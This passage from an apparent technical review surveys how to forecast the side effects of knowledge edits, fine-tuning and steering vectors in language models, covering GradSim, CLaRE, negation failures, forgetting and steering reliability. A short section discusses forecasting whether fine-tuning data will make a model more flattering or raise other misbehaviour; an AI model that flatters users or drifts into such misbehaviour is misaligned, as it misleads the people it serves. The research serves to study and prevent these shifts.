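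Huang and colleagues also edited one fact at a time in GPT-J and checked its neighbours. They report average rates of 62.53% for wanted changes and 64.74% for harmful ones. The wanted rate is about three times the logical generalisation score on Llama 3 8B. The models differ, and so do the lists of consequences, because Huang and colleagues built their own neighbourhoods around the RippleEdits edits. A propagation rate is therefore specific to a method and a list of consequences, and a forecaster shouldn't apply it to other kinds of consequence.

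Results are equally uneven for facts that should stay the same. When Park and Jo made 100 edits about popular subjects, relation specificity was between 0.41 and 0.65 in left-to-right models, which is roughly consistent with a high rate of harm. Preservation was perfect in every condition, but this is weak evidence that the models kept all the remaining correct items, because the original scoring rule accepts an answer that contains any one of them.

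### The gradient argument

An edit can only bring about a consequence if the weight change that produces the new fact also moves the answer to the related question. For small changes, gradients show whether it does. Let P_x be the probability of a given answer to question x, and let g_x be its gradient, the list of slopes of P_x with respect to the weights. To raise P_x, we move the weights by a small step εg_x. To first order,

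change in P_x ≈ ε(g_x·g_x)

change in P_y ≈ ε(g_x·g_y)

The second answer therefore rises if the dot product of the gradients is positive, falls if it is negative and stays put if it is zero. GradSim is the cosine between g_x and g_y. Dividing one change by the other gives

change in P_y / change in P_x ≈ GradSim × ‖g_y‖ / ‖g_x‖

If g_x = (3, 4) and g_y = (4, 3), GradSim is 0.96 and the second probability moves 0.96 times as far as the first. If g_y = (0.4, 0.3), GradSim is still 0.96, but the second probability moves only 0.096 times as far. Predicting how far the second probability moves therefore requires the lengths of the gradients, which GradSim discards.

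For a single matrix, the gradient can be split into two parts. If only one token matters in each question, the gradient is δkᵀ, where k is the key at that token and δ is the slope of the answer's probability with respect to the matrix's output there. It follows that

GradSim = cos(k_x, k_y) × cos(δ_x, δ_y)

Two questions that begin with "Leonardo DiCaprio" have the same key at the end of his name, so the cosine between their keys is 1. GradSim then depends on whether a change in the value that favours one answer also favours the other. If the keys have a cosine of 0.9 but the slopes have a cosine of −0.5, GradSim is the product, −0.45, and making one answer more likely makes the other less likely. The interference coefficient uses only the keys, so it can't distinguish a helpful shift from a harmful one.

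Because GradSim uses the model's original answers, a high score means that "United States" and "English" should lose probability together, but it doesn't show that "Arabic" will replace "English". An editor who has already chosen the new value can forecast this more directly by applying the first-order formula for rank-one edits to the probability of "Arabic".

The same formula shows why Compositionality II is difficult. The question about Indenbirken's son doesn't contain DiCaprio's name, so the edited key may not occur at any of its tokens. If the interference coefficient is near zero at every token, the edit adds almost nothing and the model should still give the old answer. The edit can take effect only if the layers before the edited one identify the son as DiCaprio.

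### How well GradSim predicts

Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using ROME and MEMIT. They measured each consequence in three ways: how many of 50 sampled answers contained the right one, how much its log-probability rose, and how large that rise was relative to the rise for the edited fact. On the four types of fact that should change, GradSim correlated positively with success, with a Pearson correlation of up to 0.85. (Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line.)

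This is the highest of several results. The points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim ranks facts poorly within each. To predict which consequences of a successful edit will follow, a forecaster needs the correlation within the successful cluster.

GradSim did not correlate significantly with the change in log-probability on facts that should stay the same, so a low GradSim is not evidence that a fact is safe from unwanted changes. Qin and colleagues take the result as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where changes are expected. But a gradient contains no information about whether a fact ought to change, so if GradSim measured the spread of an edit in general, it should also predict unwanted changes. One possible explanation is that unwanted changes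 come mostly from effects too large for a first-order forecast.

GradSim also requires a backward pass for each fact. Baser and colleagues timed it at 0.76 to 0.80 seconds per pair of facts, compared with about 0.31 seconds for their own score.

### The neighbourhood of an edit

Huang and colleagues looked for properties of the unedited model that go with successful and harmful spread. For each edit, they computed the cosine between its key and its neighbours' keys, and a version of GradSim restricted to the edited layer. They also measured how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster together:

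λ = 1 / (mean squared distance of these keys from their average)

They then sorted the edits into thirds by each measure and compared the results of five editing methods. Most clearly, edits surrounded by a dense group of preserved facts did more damage, without a comparable gain in propagation. Edits with higher gradient similarity propagated better under most methods, but gradient similarity was only weakly related to damage, much as Qin and colleagues found.

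The closer the keys of preserved facts were to the key of the edited fact, the more often those facts broke. Facts that should change did best when their keys were moderately close, and could do worse when they were very close. Huang and colleagues attribute this decline to neighbours that need different new values. The split of GradSim into two cosines supports this explanation, because facts with nearly the same key receive nearly the same added vector, and a vector that produces "Syria" may not produce "Arabic".

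These patterns are correlations across groups of edits, so they suit ranking planned edits by risk better than predicting a particular answer. λ also can't be compared between models or layers, because halving all distances quadruples it. If all the preserved facts begin with the same subject, their keys at its last token are identical and λ is infinite.

### Negation

After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, the models that Qin and colleagues tested also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated sentences had very similar gradients (high GradSim), and their likelihoods changed almost proportionally. The high GradSim correctly indicated that the edit would spread to the negated sentence, where the new answer is wrong. This failure doesn't fit the explanation in the paper's abstract, which attributes its failure cases to very low GradSim.

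The calculation for rank-one edits gives the same forecast without gradients. Since "not" comes after DiCaprio's name, the edit adds the same vector at the end of the name in both sentences. The model can avoid the error only if its later layers use "not" to counteract that vector.

Edited facts often fail to carry their consequences with them. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of nine methods. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the test was whether the model then contradicted the edit by completing "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The table gives the range of results across the nine methods on each of four datasets.

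| Dataset | New answer to the original question | New answer to the negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method fails on every dataset, but their Wiki-CounterFact results don't support this, because the negated question rarely produced the new answer there. They also tried the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and then asking the ordinary question. On Multi-CounterFact, the model answered "English" in 75.6% to 86.4% of cases. The new value vector is chosen only to make "English" likely, and it has that effect with or without the negation.

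Language models fail some tests of a fact's consequences even before an edit. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight unedited models negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases. On questions drawn from RippleEdits, the rate was 86.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 49.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. A failure on a negated question after an edit may therefore not be caused by the edit, so a forecaster should first ask the unedited model the same question and check whether it repeats its current answer.

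Yoon and colleagues traced how the models process negation. In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" shifted the activation at the last prompt token in a similar direction for all questions (average cosine of 0.85 with the mean shift). Later layers retrieved the original answer less strongly and promoted another answer of the same type. When this suppression was too weak, the model still gave the original answer, which happened more often when the model was confident.

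This suggests a rough forecast: an edit should make negation errors more likely if it gives the new answer a larger lead over its nearest rival than the old answer had. For example, if "not" lowers the top answer by 4 logits relative to its nearest rival, an answer that leads by 3 logits will no longer be the top answer, but one that leads by 6 still will. Nobody seems to have tested this on edited models, and the size of this drop may vary with the question.

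### The right word in the wrong place, and other languages

Qin and colleagues also describe over-ripple, in which the edited model answers a related question with the edit's target. When they asked for DiCaprio's language, the edited model often answered "Syria". To explain this, they compared the gradient for the edited fact with two gradients for the language question, one with "Syria" as the answer and one with "Arabic". The gradient for "Syria" was much more similar. In this case, low similarity for the correct answer does accompany failure, but only the comparison with the wrong answer shows what the model will say instead. Both similarities can be computed before the edit, so a forecaster can check each related question and expect over-ripple wherever the edit's target scores higher than the correct answer.

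The same problem arises whenever the correct answer is not the word the edit promotes. Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B on Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original questions but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly.

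In ordinary gradient training, the lower a word's probability before training, the further it tends to spread into unrelated contexts afterwards. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from a single text that joy is associated with the colour vermilion, and then used "vermilion" for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. Of the measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability had the most robust correlation with this spread, which appeared when that probability was below about one in a thousand. Counterfactual edits, such as making DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, usually have very unlikely targets, so they may be especially prone to this spread. However, the result comes from training on texts, not from using ROME or MEMIT.

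Qin and colleagues used one language to edit facts in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, and asked about them in the other. The new answers rarely carried over, and GradSim was mostly near zero. Of the paper's cases, this one best fits its general claim that failures coincide with low similarity.

Gradient similarity (GradSim) indicates which answers will change together when the weights change, which depends on how the model computes them. An English sentence and its Chinese translation have almost unrelated gradients even though they state the same fact, while a sentence and its negation have nearly the same gradients. The forecaster therefore has to work out separately which answers should logically change together, then compare that with what GradSim predicts.

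### Writing the consequences in

An editor can also edit each consequence directly instead of relying on the original edit to spread. Dong and colleagues do this with ChainEdit, which first collects rules by searching Wikidata for relations that often occur together, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse. It then uses the language model to select the rules that usually hold. For each edit, it applies the matching rules and adds the resulting edits to the batch. If the edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits Alice's mother to be Mary at the same time.

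With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%. The original edit's success rate fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because Alice's father and Alice's mother share a key, and a matrix can't return two different values for one key. A version of MEMIT that merges edits about the same subject brought the success rate back up to 98.2%, with logical generalisation at 61.5%.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether models fail only because they lack the connecting facts, by removing every question that depended on a fact the model did not know. With the merging version of MEMIT, logical generalisation without ChainEdit hardly changed, from 19.3% to 19.5%, but with ChainEdit it rose to 71.0%. Knowing the connecting facts is therefore not enough for a consequence to follow from a weight edit.

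When the prompt stated the connecting fact, the score on two-hop questions rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, but the logical generalisation score without ChainEdit rose only to 33.1%. The connecting fact often contains the answer to the two-hop question, so some of the two-hop gain may come from copying. Still, a forecaster can expect a two-hop consequence to appear more often when the prompt supplies the connecting fact.

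The default forecast from these results is that a consequence that needs a rule will probably not follow by itself, at least for popular subjects, but has a much better chance if the editor writes it in. The figures of 59% to 71% may be too high for other consequences, because Dong and colleagues looked for rules about the relations that RippleEdits tests. With MEMIT, ChainEdit raised the score on two-hop questions only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

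Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, checks an edit before changing the weights. It chooses new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, then measures how likely the correct answers are with those values in place. It abandons the edit if the loss exceeds 1.4 for the main answer or for more than one consequence. A loss of 1.4 corresponds to an average probability of about 25% per token.

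On Llama 3 8B, the check rejected 3.7% of edits and raised logical generalisation from 66.4% to 72.1%, measured over all edits, including the rejected ones. Rejecting an edit can hardly improve that edit's own consequences, so the gain must come from the other edits, presumably because bad edits in a long sequence damage those around them. Forecasting which edits will go wrong can therefore be useful even when the editor cannot repair them.

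An editor who writes in a fact's consequences must also decide what they are. If Alice gains a new sibling, Carol, the rule that siblings have the same father allows either changing Alice's father to match Carol's or changing Carol's to match Alice's. ChainEdit stores both options and lets the user choose, since the edit doesn't determine which is right. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands, and each added edit can damage other facts.

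## Forecasting which unrelated facts and abilities an edit will damage

An editor can deduce which facts should change with an edit, but not which ones it will damage by accident, since those may have nothing to do with the edit's subject. To find the few worth checking or protecting, a forecaster needs a score that can be computed quickly for thousands of facts.

### One stored activation per fact

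Baser and colleagues propose a score called CLaRE. It relies on the critical layers, the band of MLP layers where causal tracing finds the largest effects on factual answers. For each fact, the forecaster runs the unedited model on a prompt such as "The capital of Denmark is", stops at the last critical layer, and stores the residual stream h at the last token of the subject. The score for facts i and j is the cosine

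CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ·hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The last critical layer is layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. For models without tracing results, Baser and colleagues suggest using the layer a third of the way up. In these three models, the correlation with damage at that layer was within 0.015 of the correlation at the best layer.

To test the score, they sampled 1,000 pairs of facts per model, each with a fact to edit and a control fact that should stay the same. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, and RECT; the last two limit the size of the weight change. They measured how much the log-probability of the control fact's original answer changed in either direction, and the distance between the full logit vectors before and after the edit. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the five methods, with GradSim, the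 gradient cosine described earlier, for comparison.

| Model | Measure of damage | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Answer's log-probability | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Logit distance | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | Answer's log-probability | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| GPT-J | Logit distance | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer's log-probability | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |
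| Llama 3 8B | Logit distance | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |

CLaRE also needs far less storage. In Llama 3 8B, a fact's vector takes up 16 kilobytes, while its gradient takes up 32 gigabytes, so all 11,427 facts fit in about 190 megabytes instead of 370 terabytes. Peak memory use was 31.5 gigabytes, compared with 91.8 gigabytes when using gradients.

The average speed-up was 2.74, but this is a poor guide to the speed-up on large collections. Fixed overhead probably accounts for most of the measured time, because the timings hardly differ between models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and computing the cosine of two short vectors supposedly takes a tenth of a second. The true speed-up may be larger, because CLaRE needs only about a third of a forward pass per fact.

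### How much weight the correlations can bear

Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of damage, as measured in a trial with AlphaEdit. This selection raises the correlation between a score and the damage. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, a correlation of 0.5 among ordinary pairs becomes 0.87 when the selection triples the standard deviation of the damage. The selection raises GradSim's correlation too, so comparing the two scores is more informative than looking at either correlation alone. For randomly chosen pairs, most of which an edit hardly affects, a forecaster should expect lower correlations than those in the table.

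The Llama 3 results are also inconsistent. In a layer-by-layer analysis that supposedly uses the same pairs, the correlation with logit distance at the last critical layer is only 0.62 to 0.71.

Both measures of damage ignore direction. A control fact whose answer becomes ten times more likely counts as much as one whose answer becomes ten times less likely. Logit distance can be large even when every probability stays the same. For example, adding 0.1 to every logit in a 50,000-token vocabulary gives a distance of 22. Ignoring direction also puts GradSim at a disadvantage, because a strongly negative GradSim predicts a large change in the opposite direction. Using its absolute value would make the comparison fairer.

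Damage rose sharply above a cosine of about 0.7, but it also varied more there. Baser and colleagues list some high-cosine pairs as almost unaffected by an edit. Changing Denmark's capital to London did move the log-probability of Stockholm as Sweden's capital by only 0.07, despite a cosine of 0.88. But in another listed pair, with a cosine of 0.93, the log-probability moved by 2.12, a factor of eight in probability. Low cosines predicted the effect of an edit more reliably, as few pairs below the threshold changed much.

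All three models are small and more than two years old. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send different tokens through different MLPs, so two facts with similar residual streams might not both pass through the edited matrix.

### Why an ordinary cosine works

For a ROME edit, the shift at the edited matrix depends on the interference coefficient p, which compares keys after whitening. CLaRE compares residual streams without whitening, and only at one token. The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a key with a cosine of 0.6 had a p of zero, so CLaRE's high correlations are surprising.

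One explanation is that the test mostly required coarse distinctions. Two European capitals may well have a high cosine and a high p, while a capital and a film star's birthplace may have low values of both. Almost any reasonable similarity score would then rank the pairs well, even if whitening were better at ranking one capital against another. This would fit the finding that the choice of layer hardly matters.

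Another possibility is that the cosine captures how later layers respond to the added vector, which p leaves out. The change in an answer depends on both p and that response. Later layers probably process two facts with similar residual streams in similar ways, so a vector that changes one answer is likely to disturb the other.

The paper's results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The cosine ranked damage better than GradSim on these pairs, but the paper compared it only with GradSim. The differences between editing methods don't help either. AlphaEdit removes the directions in which ordinary keys vary most, so an unwhitened cosine should predict damage worst for AlphaEdit's edits. It did in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama 3 the cosine's correlation with logit distance was highest for AlphaEdit among the five methods.

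Computing p for the same 1,000 pairs would settle which score is better, especially if the comparison were repeated among pairs with a cosine above 0.7. This would take little extra work, because the same forward pass provides the keys and the editing code already has the matrix C. Until then, it makes sense for a forecaster using ROME or MEMIT to compute both scores and check the facts that either one flags.

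### Links that a knowledge graph does not contain

Baser and colleagues turn the scores into an entanglement graph by linking any two facts with a cosine above 0.7. One cluster in GPT-J contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links join facts about different subjects. Protecting only facts about the edited subject would leave nearly all of the cluster unprotected. Baser and colleagues suggest protecting the whole cluster during an edit, but did not test whether this reduces damage.

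In GPT-J's graph, Kate Winslet's citizenship has the most links, 1,257. The highest count is 296 in GPT-2 XL and 89 in Llama 3. The paper describes the linked facts as ones the edit "affects", but a link means only that the cosine is high, and the counts don't measure damage. They also don't show that GPT-J is more fragile than Llama 3, since the typical cosine between two facts may differ between models. Setting the cut-off at a fixed percentile of each model's cosines would make the graphs easier to compare.

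Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, tested whether damage from an edit spreads by similarity or by factual links. They took 30,319 facts from Wikidata, edited up to 200 of them in GPT-2 XL, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model assigns a text lower probability. They grouped the other facts by distance from the edits, both in the knowledge graph and in a graph that links facts with similar embeddings. The table shows the average change in perplexity after 200 MEMIT edits to closely connected facts.

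| Distance from the edits | Knowledge graph | Similarity graph |
|---|---|---|
| One link | −0.66 | 1.18 |
| Two links | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Not connected | 2.61 | −0.80 |

The most damaged facts were those with no connection to the edits in the knowledge graph and those nearest to the edits in the similarity graph. This pattern disappears once a method has severely damaged the model. For example, 200 ROME edits raised perplexity by about 200 at every distance in both graphs.

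Wang and colleagues report that even the best existing editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. Elsewhere they define a significant change as one more than two standard deviations above the mean, and describe the changes as roughly normally distributed. That rule would flag about 2.3% of facts however much damage the edit did, so it is unclear what the 16.51% measures.

Their repair method, SIR, makes the edit and then edits a few of the other facts back to their original answers. They report that it reduces the damage by 54.75%. After 200 scattered edits, repairing five facts reduced the rise in perplexity among unconnected facts in the knowledge graph from 4.05 with MEMIT to 1.24. Among the facts most similar to the edits, the rise fell only from 1.54 to 1.42. The paper gives two descriptions of how the facts to repair are chosen, by measured damage and by similarity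 to the edited fact. Only a choice by similarity could be made before the edit, and the small improvement among the most similar facts is not encouraging for that approach.

### Popular answers

Counting links in an ordinary knowledge graph may still help predict the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts and defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts that share its answer, so a fact whose answer is "United States" is very popular. They changed one fact at a time in four recent models of 2 to 31 billion parameters, using LoRA fine-tuning instead of a rank-one edit. Each update used 150 questions about the new fact and 500 others meant to keep the rest of the model stable. They then retested facts up to five links away that the model had answered correctly before the update.

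Across about 139,000 tests, 36% of these answers became wrong, ranging from 21% in Gemma 4 31B to 52% in Qwen3.5 9B. Popular facts broke more often than unpopular ones in all four models. Similar names explained little of the damage because fewer than 1% of pairs had nearly identical names, although the failure rate for those pairs was 64%.

The paper has weaker support for the other half of its claim, that updating a popular fact does more damage elsewhere. In a breakdown for Qwen3.5 9B, ten updates to popular facts broke 80.5% of the tested answers, and ten updates to rare facts broke 85.1%. The rare facts had few direct neighbours to test, but updating them also did more damage three, four and five links away.

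Much of this damage may not spread along links. In the same model, the failure rate fell only from 93.9% at one link to 74.6% at five. After a batch of 100 updates from another dataset, 89.9% of answers about facts that shared no entity with the updates became wrong. Popular answers might become wrong more often because the model partly guesses them. "United States" is a good guess for many questions, and a guess is easier to overturn than a well-learned fact.

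Zhang and colleagues also used popularity to choose which facts to protect. During training, they penalised changes to the model's answers on 100 popular facts from elsewhere in the graph. This reduced the average failure rate in Qwen3.5 9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, while protecting random facts reduced it to 74.7% and protecting rare ones to 71.6%. Rare facts worked better than random ones, which suggests that popularity is not the only thing that makes a fact worth protecting.

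### Forgetting after ordinary training

The unwhitened overlap has a theoretical basis for LoRA and full fine-tuning because both follow gradients. As in the earlier argument about GradSim, the gradient for a single matrix is a column vector times the training example's key, k_e. One gradient step therefore changes the value at another key k_j by (k_e·k_j)/(k_e·k_e) times the change at k_e. With k_e = (2, 1) and the C from the earlier example, ROME and a gradient step rank two other keys in opposite order.

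| Key | Share of the shift with ROME | Share of the shift with one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, extend this reasoning from one matrix to the whole model. If training on example i changes its logits by Δf(xᵢ), the first-order forecast for example j is

Δf(xⱼ) ≈ Θ(xⱼ, xᵢ) Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)⁻¹ Δf(xᵢ)

where Θ contains the dot products of the logits' gradients. When only the final layer is trained, these gradients are just the model's last activations, so the forecast takes little computation. When more of the model is trained, it takes a backward pass for every word in the vocabulary at every output position.

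In one reported case, correcting a model's answer about public relations made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates. On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, though neither word mattered there. On the weight-loss pair, the same logits fell by 0.26 and 0.40, enough to reverse a lead of 0.07 for "duplicates". These drops were 8% and 11% of the first two, and the answer flipped only because the percentages differed. A single percentage for both words would have had to exceed 17.5% to flip it, which is 0.07 divided by the difference of 0.40 between the first two drops. A forecast that uses one similarity number for all words can therefore miss this kind of failure.

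Jin and Ren corrected one error at a time in three models of up to 3 billion parameters and forecast which examples from 36 earlier tasks each correction would break. They scored the forecasts by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that broke with the share of broken examples that were flagged. The table compares three methods: a count of how often earlier corrections had broken each example, the formula with the model's last activations in place of gradients, and a classifier trained on earlier corrections.

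| Model and trained part | Earlier failures | Formula | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, final layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, final layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |

The formula works where it is nearly exact and fails when the whole model is trained. The classifier does better, but on FLAN-T5 it barely improves on counting earlier failures. Its advantage also shrinks on new kinds of task. In a separate test on BART0, its F1 fell from 75 to 50, while counting earlier failures scored 46. The forecasts still helped reduce forgetting. When BART0 learned a series of corrections, it lost 9.3% of its earlier accuracy if training included no old examples, 5.8% if it included random ones, and 1.6% if it included those the classifier flagged.

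A follow-up study gives more reason to doubt that similarity predicts damage. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 passages from the models' original training data. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the damage had a Spearman correlation of only 0.02 with the similarity of activations and 0.05 with the dot product of gradients. CLaRE's much higher correlations therefore may not carry over from editing one fact to training on a whole task.

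Forgetting caused by other tasks did predict forgetting caused by a new one. The product of one number per task and one number per passage accounted for more than half of the variance, so a passage forgotten after training on one task is likely to be forgotten after training on others. To forecast the damage from a new task, the follow-up study measures it on 30 passages and estimates the rest from tasks with known results. For an instruction-tuned OLMo model, this reached an F1 of 58.2, compared with 55.5 for a classifier based on text similarity and 6.4 for random guessing. The method requires training the model on the new task for at least the first 10% of the steps, so it is closer to stopping early than to a forecast made beforehand.

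### Surprising words

Some forecasts need only the training text and the unedited model. One relies on the rule behind the earlier vermilion example, that a keyword tends to spread into unrelated contexts if its probability before training is below about one in a thousand. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* measures this spread as the average, over unrelated prompts on the same theme, of

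P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

The researchers trained a model separately on each of 1,320 short texts. Each text had one of twelve keywords, with 110 texts per keyword. The relevant measure is the probability that the model, before training on a text, gives the keyword at the point where it appears in that text.

The relationship also held among texts with the same keyword, which all have the same starting probabilities on the test prompts. This comparison matters because a ratio like this could favour rare words automatically, since a word that starts at 10% can't become more than ten times as likely. The relationship appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and after as few as three presentations of a text. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data, so the rule applies mainly to weight changes.

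To test whether a surprising keyword causes the spread, the researchers rewrote the 48 texts that had spread most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword more predictable. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Part of the drop probably occurred because the texts were chosen for their extreme results, but other ways of expanding the same texts reduced the spread by less. Before fine-tuning on a surprising fact, an editor can therefore check the keyword's probability and rewrite the text if that probability is very low.

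*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to have found the opposite, but it measured absolute changes. When models were trained on data with no intended preference for any animal, the traits with the highest initial probability fluctuated most (r = 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). A rise from 20% to 25% is larger in absolute terms than a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, but much smaller as a ratio. A forecaster has to decide which kind of change matters before choosing a rule.

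### Behaviours that training data will shift

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour, for example by making it more inclined to flatter users. *Persona Vectors* (2025) forecasts this by projecting the training data onto a steering vector for the behaviour. If xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the response in the training data and yᵢ′ the response the untrained model gives by itself, the score is

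(1/N) Σ (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ′))·v̂

where h is the average activation over the response and v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If the training responses average 3.0 along the flattery vector and the model's own responses average 1.2, the score is 1.8, and training should make the model more flattering. Subtracting the model's own responses matters because some prompts invite flattery from any model.

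The forecast assumes that training moves the model along the same direction that separates the responses, but some of the movement may be common to all fine-tuning. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 24 traits and recorded how each model's activations shifted on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, even when the traits were behavioural opposites. About half the length of each shift lay along one direction common to all the fine-tuned models, which alone would give two otherwise perpendicular shifts a cosine of about 0.27. If a steering vector partly points along this common direction, activations could shift along the vector after almost any fine-tuning, whatever the data contained.

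In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model read the training data. Their benchmark asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will significantly increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Leading models did poorly when asked directly, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. The researchers' method reached 0.801 on stronger models and datasets that it had not seen. It combines four numbers in a logistic regression: how often the misbehaviour emerged in earlier runs, how consistently the data encourages it, the highest such rating for any misbehaviour, and how often the model shows it before fine-tuning.

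The regression relies almost entirely on the highest rating, which is the same for every misbehaviour, so the method mainly forecasts whether a dataset is harmful, and much less which behaviour will get worse. Its probabilities are only moderately informative. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting the overall rate of about 22%. The benchmark measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and when Chen and colleagues used the ratings to remove suspect training examples, the improvement on those questions did not clearly extend to open conversation.

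The benchmark doesn't include the persona-vector score, so it can't show whether forecasts from activations would be better than forecasts from reading the data. It accounts for general drift by counting a misbehaviour only if it increases more than it does after harmless fine-tuning. A forecaster using a persona vector could do the same by fine-tuning once on harmless data and measuring how far the activations move along v̂.

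## Forecasting whether a steering vector will work on a given input

A weight edit usually succeeds on the fact it targets, so most of the uncertainty is about its effect on other facts. With steering, even the intended effect is uncertain, because a vector that works on most prompts may have no effect on some and the opposite effect on others. The examples used to build a vector can help predict which behaviours it can steer and at which layer. Forecasting the result for a single prompt is harder, and most methods researchers have tested for this need a short run with the vector applied.

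### How much the effect varies between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the problem on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them sets of questions about traits such as narcissism or a preference for immediate rewards. In each question, one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. They built one vector per dataset from the activations at the answer token, then steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B at layer 21. For each question they measured

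m(α) = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The steerability s of an input is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven points. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, this is

s = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α·m(α) / 7

If m rises steadily from −2 at the lowest strength to 1 at the highest, s is 1, so each unit of strength adds one logit in favour of the behaviour. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

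In every dataset, steerability varied widely and was negative for some inputs. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector moved them the wrong way. This is hardly better than a random direction, which would move about half the wrong way.

A dataset's steerability is the mean of its inputs' slopes, so it can hide inputs that the vector steers the wrong way. If half the inputs have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the mean is 1 and the vector looks moderately effective. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of slopes in many of the datasets with low steerability, and in some of these one cluster was negative.

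The format of the questions explained part of the variation in steerability. A vector often worked better when the behaviour's answer was one particular letter, even though the training examples contained equal numbers of each answer option. That letter was B in a dataset about corrigibility and A in one about self-awareness. Vectors also tended to steer better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These two factors explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

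A model's ordinary preference for one letter cannot cause this, because a constant preference shifts m by the same amount at every strength and leaves the slope unchanged. A forecaster can separate the behaviour's effect on the slope from the letter's by asking each question with the answers in both orders. If the slope is 3 when the answer showing the behaviour is B and −1 when it is A, the behaviour contributes 1, and the letter adds 2 for B and subtracts 2 for A.

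Even a positive slope doesn't guarantee that the answer will change. If the response is linear with slope s, the answer changes at a strength of −m(0)/s. With a slope of 1, an input with m(0) = −0.5 needs a strength of 0.5, but one with m(0) = −4 needs a strength of 4, which may be enough to spoil the text. Both m(0) and the slope at zero strength, ∇m·v, can be computed from the unsteered model, and the slope takes one backward pass per question. This first-order forecast is a natural baseline for any other method of predicting the result on a single multiple-choice question.

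Later work also found the effect unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B at a strength of 1 on 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, and on 3% to 50% of inputs depending on the dataset. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. All seven worked on average, and none was clearly best.

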